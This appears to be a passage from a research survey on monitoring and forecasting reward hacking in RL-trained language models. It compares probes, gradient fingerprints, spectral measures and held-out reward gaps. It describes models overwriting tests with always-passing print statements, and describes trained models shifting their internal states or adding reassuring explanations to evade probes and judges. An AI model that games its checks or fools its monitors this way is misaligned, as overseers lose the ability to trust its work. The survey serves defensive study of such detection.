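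The shortcut direction's score also separated hacked answers from other answers with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for control directions such as formality. During training, the average score rose along with the hacking rate. Some such link is unavoidable, because hacked answers score higher and raise the average as they become more common. Wu and Tang did not show that the score rose before the hacking rate did.

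The models' behaviour gave an earlier sign. In the first ten steps or so, both models often tried to rewrite the tests but failed, because the new tests still contained checks that their code could not pass. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. They then returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always succeeded. This pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models.

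The reward stayed low while attempts to rewrite the tests failed, but counting those attempts would have revealed the danger about 25 steps before successful hacking took over. However, the attempts alone do not predict how a run will end. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding honest solutions and never returned to hacking. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, hacking returned sooner. The success rate of honest answers may therefore help predict whether early attempts will turn into lasting hacking.

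### Detectors in other models

The timing within an answer depends on the model. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B. The study used supervised fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking, not RL, so the results don't show when hacking appears in an RL run.

Wilhelm and colleagues trained one version of each model entirely on hacking examples and another entirely on ordinary instructions. They used sparse autoencoders to break the models' hidden states down into separate features, then trained linear classifiers on those features to tell the two versions apart. They tested the classifiers on models fine-tuned on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples.

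The classifiers' F1 scores on the mixed and fully hacking models ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, with GPT-4o's judgments as the reference. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are hacked with the share of hacked answers that are flagged. However, the classifiers had learned to recognise which version of a model was running, and the hacking version may also differ from the ordinary one in style.

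During reasoning, Llama's hacking score was high early and then declined, while Qwen's rose towards the end. Falcon's score rose late when the model had been trained on few hacking examples, but was steadier when it had been trained on many. A rule that checked only the first part of each answer would therefore work better for Llama than for Qwen.

Hidden states may also be a poor source of information when hacking is just beginning. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes an answer by its effect on the model's gradients instead of by the model's hidden states. On mathematics problems, these gradient fingerprints beat every hidden-state detector in the comparison during the early training steps. Early results matter because a detector that works well only after hacking has become common can't provide an early warning.

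### Training against a detector

Teams can also use a detector to prevent hacking, by lowering the reward for answers it flags. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their RL training with such a penalty and kept hacking near zero for 720 steps across three random seeds. A penalty based on an ordinary linear probe worked about as well.

The result was different when they added the detector's score to the training loss, so that gradients flowed through the detector into the model. By step 720, when they ran the known hacked answers through the trained models, the original alarm flagged none of them. The main detector still ranked hacking tokens above others, with an AUROC of at least 0.992, but its scores had all shifted below the threshold, so a nearly perfect AUROC doesn't guarantee that a monitor still works as an alarm.

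Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that reward penalties can fail too. They trained Qwen3-4B in three environments where it could raise its reward by overwriting tests, agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis or inventing facts for a biography. Each experiment used ten seeds. In the coding environment, most runs still ended in hacking when the penalty came from a simple probe or a language model judge.

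The models trained against a probe first learned hacks that the probe already missed. Later, once hacking was dominant, their hidden states shifted in a way that lowered the probe's score. With the language model judge, hacked answers more often included reassuring explanations and printed test results.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made random mistakes. Simulated monitors with only 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as the real monitors, even when the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. Random mistakes leave no pattern for a model to exploit. Better-designed penalties sometimes reduced hacking in the other two environments to its level before training, and easier problems reduced hacking overall, as Wu and Tang also found.

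### Why the pooled spectrum can miss rare hacking

A trained detector scores each answer separately, whereas effective rank summarises the hidden states of many answers at once, which can hide hacking when it is rare. The following calculation is an original illustration of this, based only on the definition of covariance, and no study listed here carries it out.

Suppose each answer supplies one hidden state, and a fraction $e$ of the answers are hacked. Hacking displaces the average hidden state by a vector $d$ but leaves the covariance around that average, $\Sigma$, unchanged. The overall mean then moves by $ed$. Honest answers lie on average at $-ed$ from the new mean and hacked answers at $(1-e)d$, so the covariance of all answers is

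$$C=\Sigma+(1-e)e^2\,dd^\top+e(1-e)^2\,dd^\top=\Sigma+e(1-e)\,dd^\top$$

If 1% of answers are hacked and the squared length of $d$ is a tenth of the original total variance, the extra variance is $0.01\times0.99\times0.1$, or about 0.1% of the total.

The effect on effective rank is smaller still. Let the hidden states vary equally in 100 directions, with $d$ along one of them:

| Share of answers hacked | Added variance | Effective rank |
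|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 99.995 |
| 10% | 0.9% | 99.7 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 98.2 |
| 100% | 0% | 100 |

Effective rank barely changes even when half the answers are hacked, and it returns to its starting value when all of them are. It could also rise slightly. If the hidden states initially varied equally in 99 directions and not at all along $d$, effective rank would increase from 99 to 99.3 when half the answers were hacked.

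Effective rank discards most of the information about hacking in the hidden states, so a detector given the direction $d$ does far better on the same data. In the example, the standard deviation along $d$ is 0.1 and hacking moves an answer by 0.316, or more than three standard deviations. If the hidden states follow a normal distribution, the position along $d$ separates hacked from honest answers with an AUC of about 0.99, however rare hacking is.

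The assumption of equal covariance matters most late in a run. A coding model might answer every problem with the same exploit, which would make the hidden states of its hacked answers nearly identical. Even if they were identical and made up 99% of the total, effective rank in the example would still be about 87, and it would collapse only once almost no honest answers remained.

Average cosine similarity has the same weakness. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that hidden states are more similar among hacked answers and among normal answers than between the two groups. Detecting this difference requires labels showing which answers are hacked. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each group and 0.3 between them, and 1% of answers are hacked, the average over all pairs drops only from 0.80 to 0.79.

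A fixed test text does not solve the problem. It contains none of the model's hacked answers, so the spectrum of its hidden states can change only if RL also alters how the network processes that text. Wu and Tang found stable concept directions, which suggests that this change could be small, but they measured three directions and not the whole spectrum.

Covariance can still help to find unusual answers one at a time. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers according to

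$$\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma_{\text{sft}}^{-1}h}$$

where $h$ represents the answer and $\Sigma_{\text{sft}}$ is the covariance for the supervised model's answers. The inverse covariance gives more weight to directions in which those answers varied little, so a small step in an unusual direction can count as much as a large step in a common one.

This approach can be used without knowing how the model will hack, but that makes it less sensitive when hacking lies along an ordinary direction. In the example with 100 equal directions, honest answers have an average squared distance of 100 from the honest mean, with a standard deviation of about 14, and hacking adds only 10. If the variance along $d$ were ten times smaller, hacking would add 100 and be easy to see. Legitimate new behaviour could also look unusual and cause false alarms.

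### Rotating weight updates

No published study seems to have tested directly whether effective rank warns of reward hacking. The closest spectral test used the model's weights. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. At steps 20 and 80, they subtracted the original weights from the current ones and found the leading singular direction of each difference. They then measured the similarity between the two directions.

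The similarity averaged about 0.8 across layers in a run that did not hack. In a hacking run it was about 0.2 lower, and it fell below 0.1 in some layers, so the leading direction of the update had rotated much more. This fits Cai and colleagues' finding that the direction normally changes in a regular way during RL.

In ordinary hacking runs, the reward levelled off near its maximum within about 50 steps. A comparison between steps 20 and 80 therefore cannot show whether the update rotated before the model learned to hack, because it includes a long period after the model had learned. A change in learning rate or training data might also rotate the update.

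Deng and colleagues showed that restricting the direction of updates can delay hacking. They trained the model briefly on clean data, kept the leading directions of the resulting weight change, and projected later RL gradients onto them. After two passes through the data, the model trained with ordinary RL had a true reward, measured without the loophole, of zero, while the restricted models scored between 0.51 and 0.53. This supports a link between update directions and hacking, but the restriction may also work by slowing learning in general.

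### Signals that do not need hidden states

Reward hacking often creates a gap between two scores that a team can measure directly. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) compares progress in the training reward with progress in the reward on held-out data. Both approach their final levels at the same pace in a healthy run, but the held-out reward lags behind when reward hacking occurs. With four answers per prompt, Nemotron-Mini-4B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat showed this lag throughout training.

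Comparing the training reward with a held-out score works only if the held-out score does not share the reward's flaw. A model that overwrites its tests will also overwrite the tests for new problems if it can still access them. If the held-out score is protected, the gap between the two directly measures the damage from hacking, so it can be used to catch hacking early but not to predict it.

Some hacks also reduce the reasoning a model needs. TRACE, the method in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), cuts the model's reasoning short at several points, makes it answer, and measures how much reward it already gets. A model that exploits a loophole scores high because it can earn the reward with little reasoning. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct began to hack during GRPO training, its TRACE score rose sharply, while the score of a model trained without hacking fell. The rise coincided with the increase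 in reward, so TRACE detected the change but was not shown to give early warning. It also takes extra computation, because the model must answer from many shortened versions of its reasoning.

Ordinary reward logs contained a similar sign for the household agents that Wang trained with a prediction bonus. The share of groups in which every attempt failed rose to 100% in the collapsed runs but fell to about 25% in healthy ones. In the two collapsed runs where Wang logged this share directly, it reached 100% at about the time success reached zero. Its earlier rise might have given some warning, but the alarm Wang tested did not use it.

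*SimHack* also forecasts hacking before a run starts, using a few smaller RL runs to simulate when a new training recipe will lead to it. Across recipes it had not seen, its prediction of the median onset was off by 11.3%, or about 23 steps for a recipe whose median onset is step 200. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. In individual runs, hacking can start well before or after the median, so a team would still need to watch each run. The forecasts were accurate enough to help choose the order of training problems, and the best orders allowed training to continue 96.6% longer without hacking.
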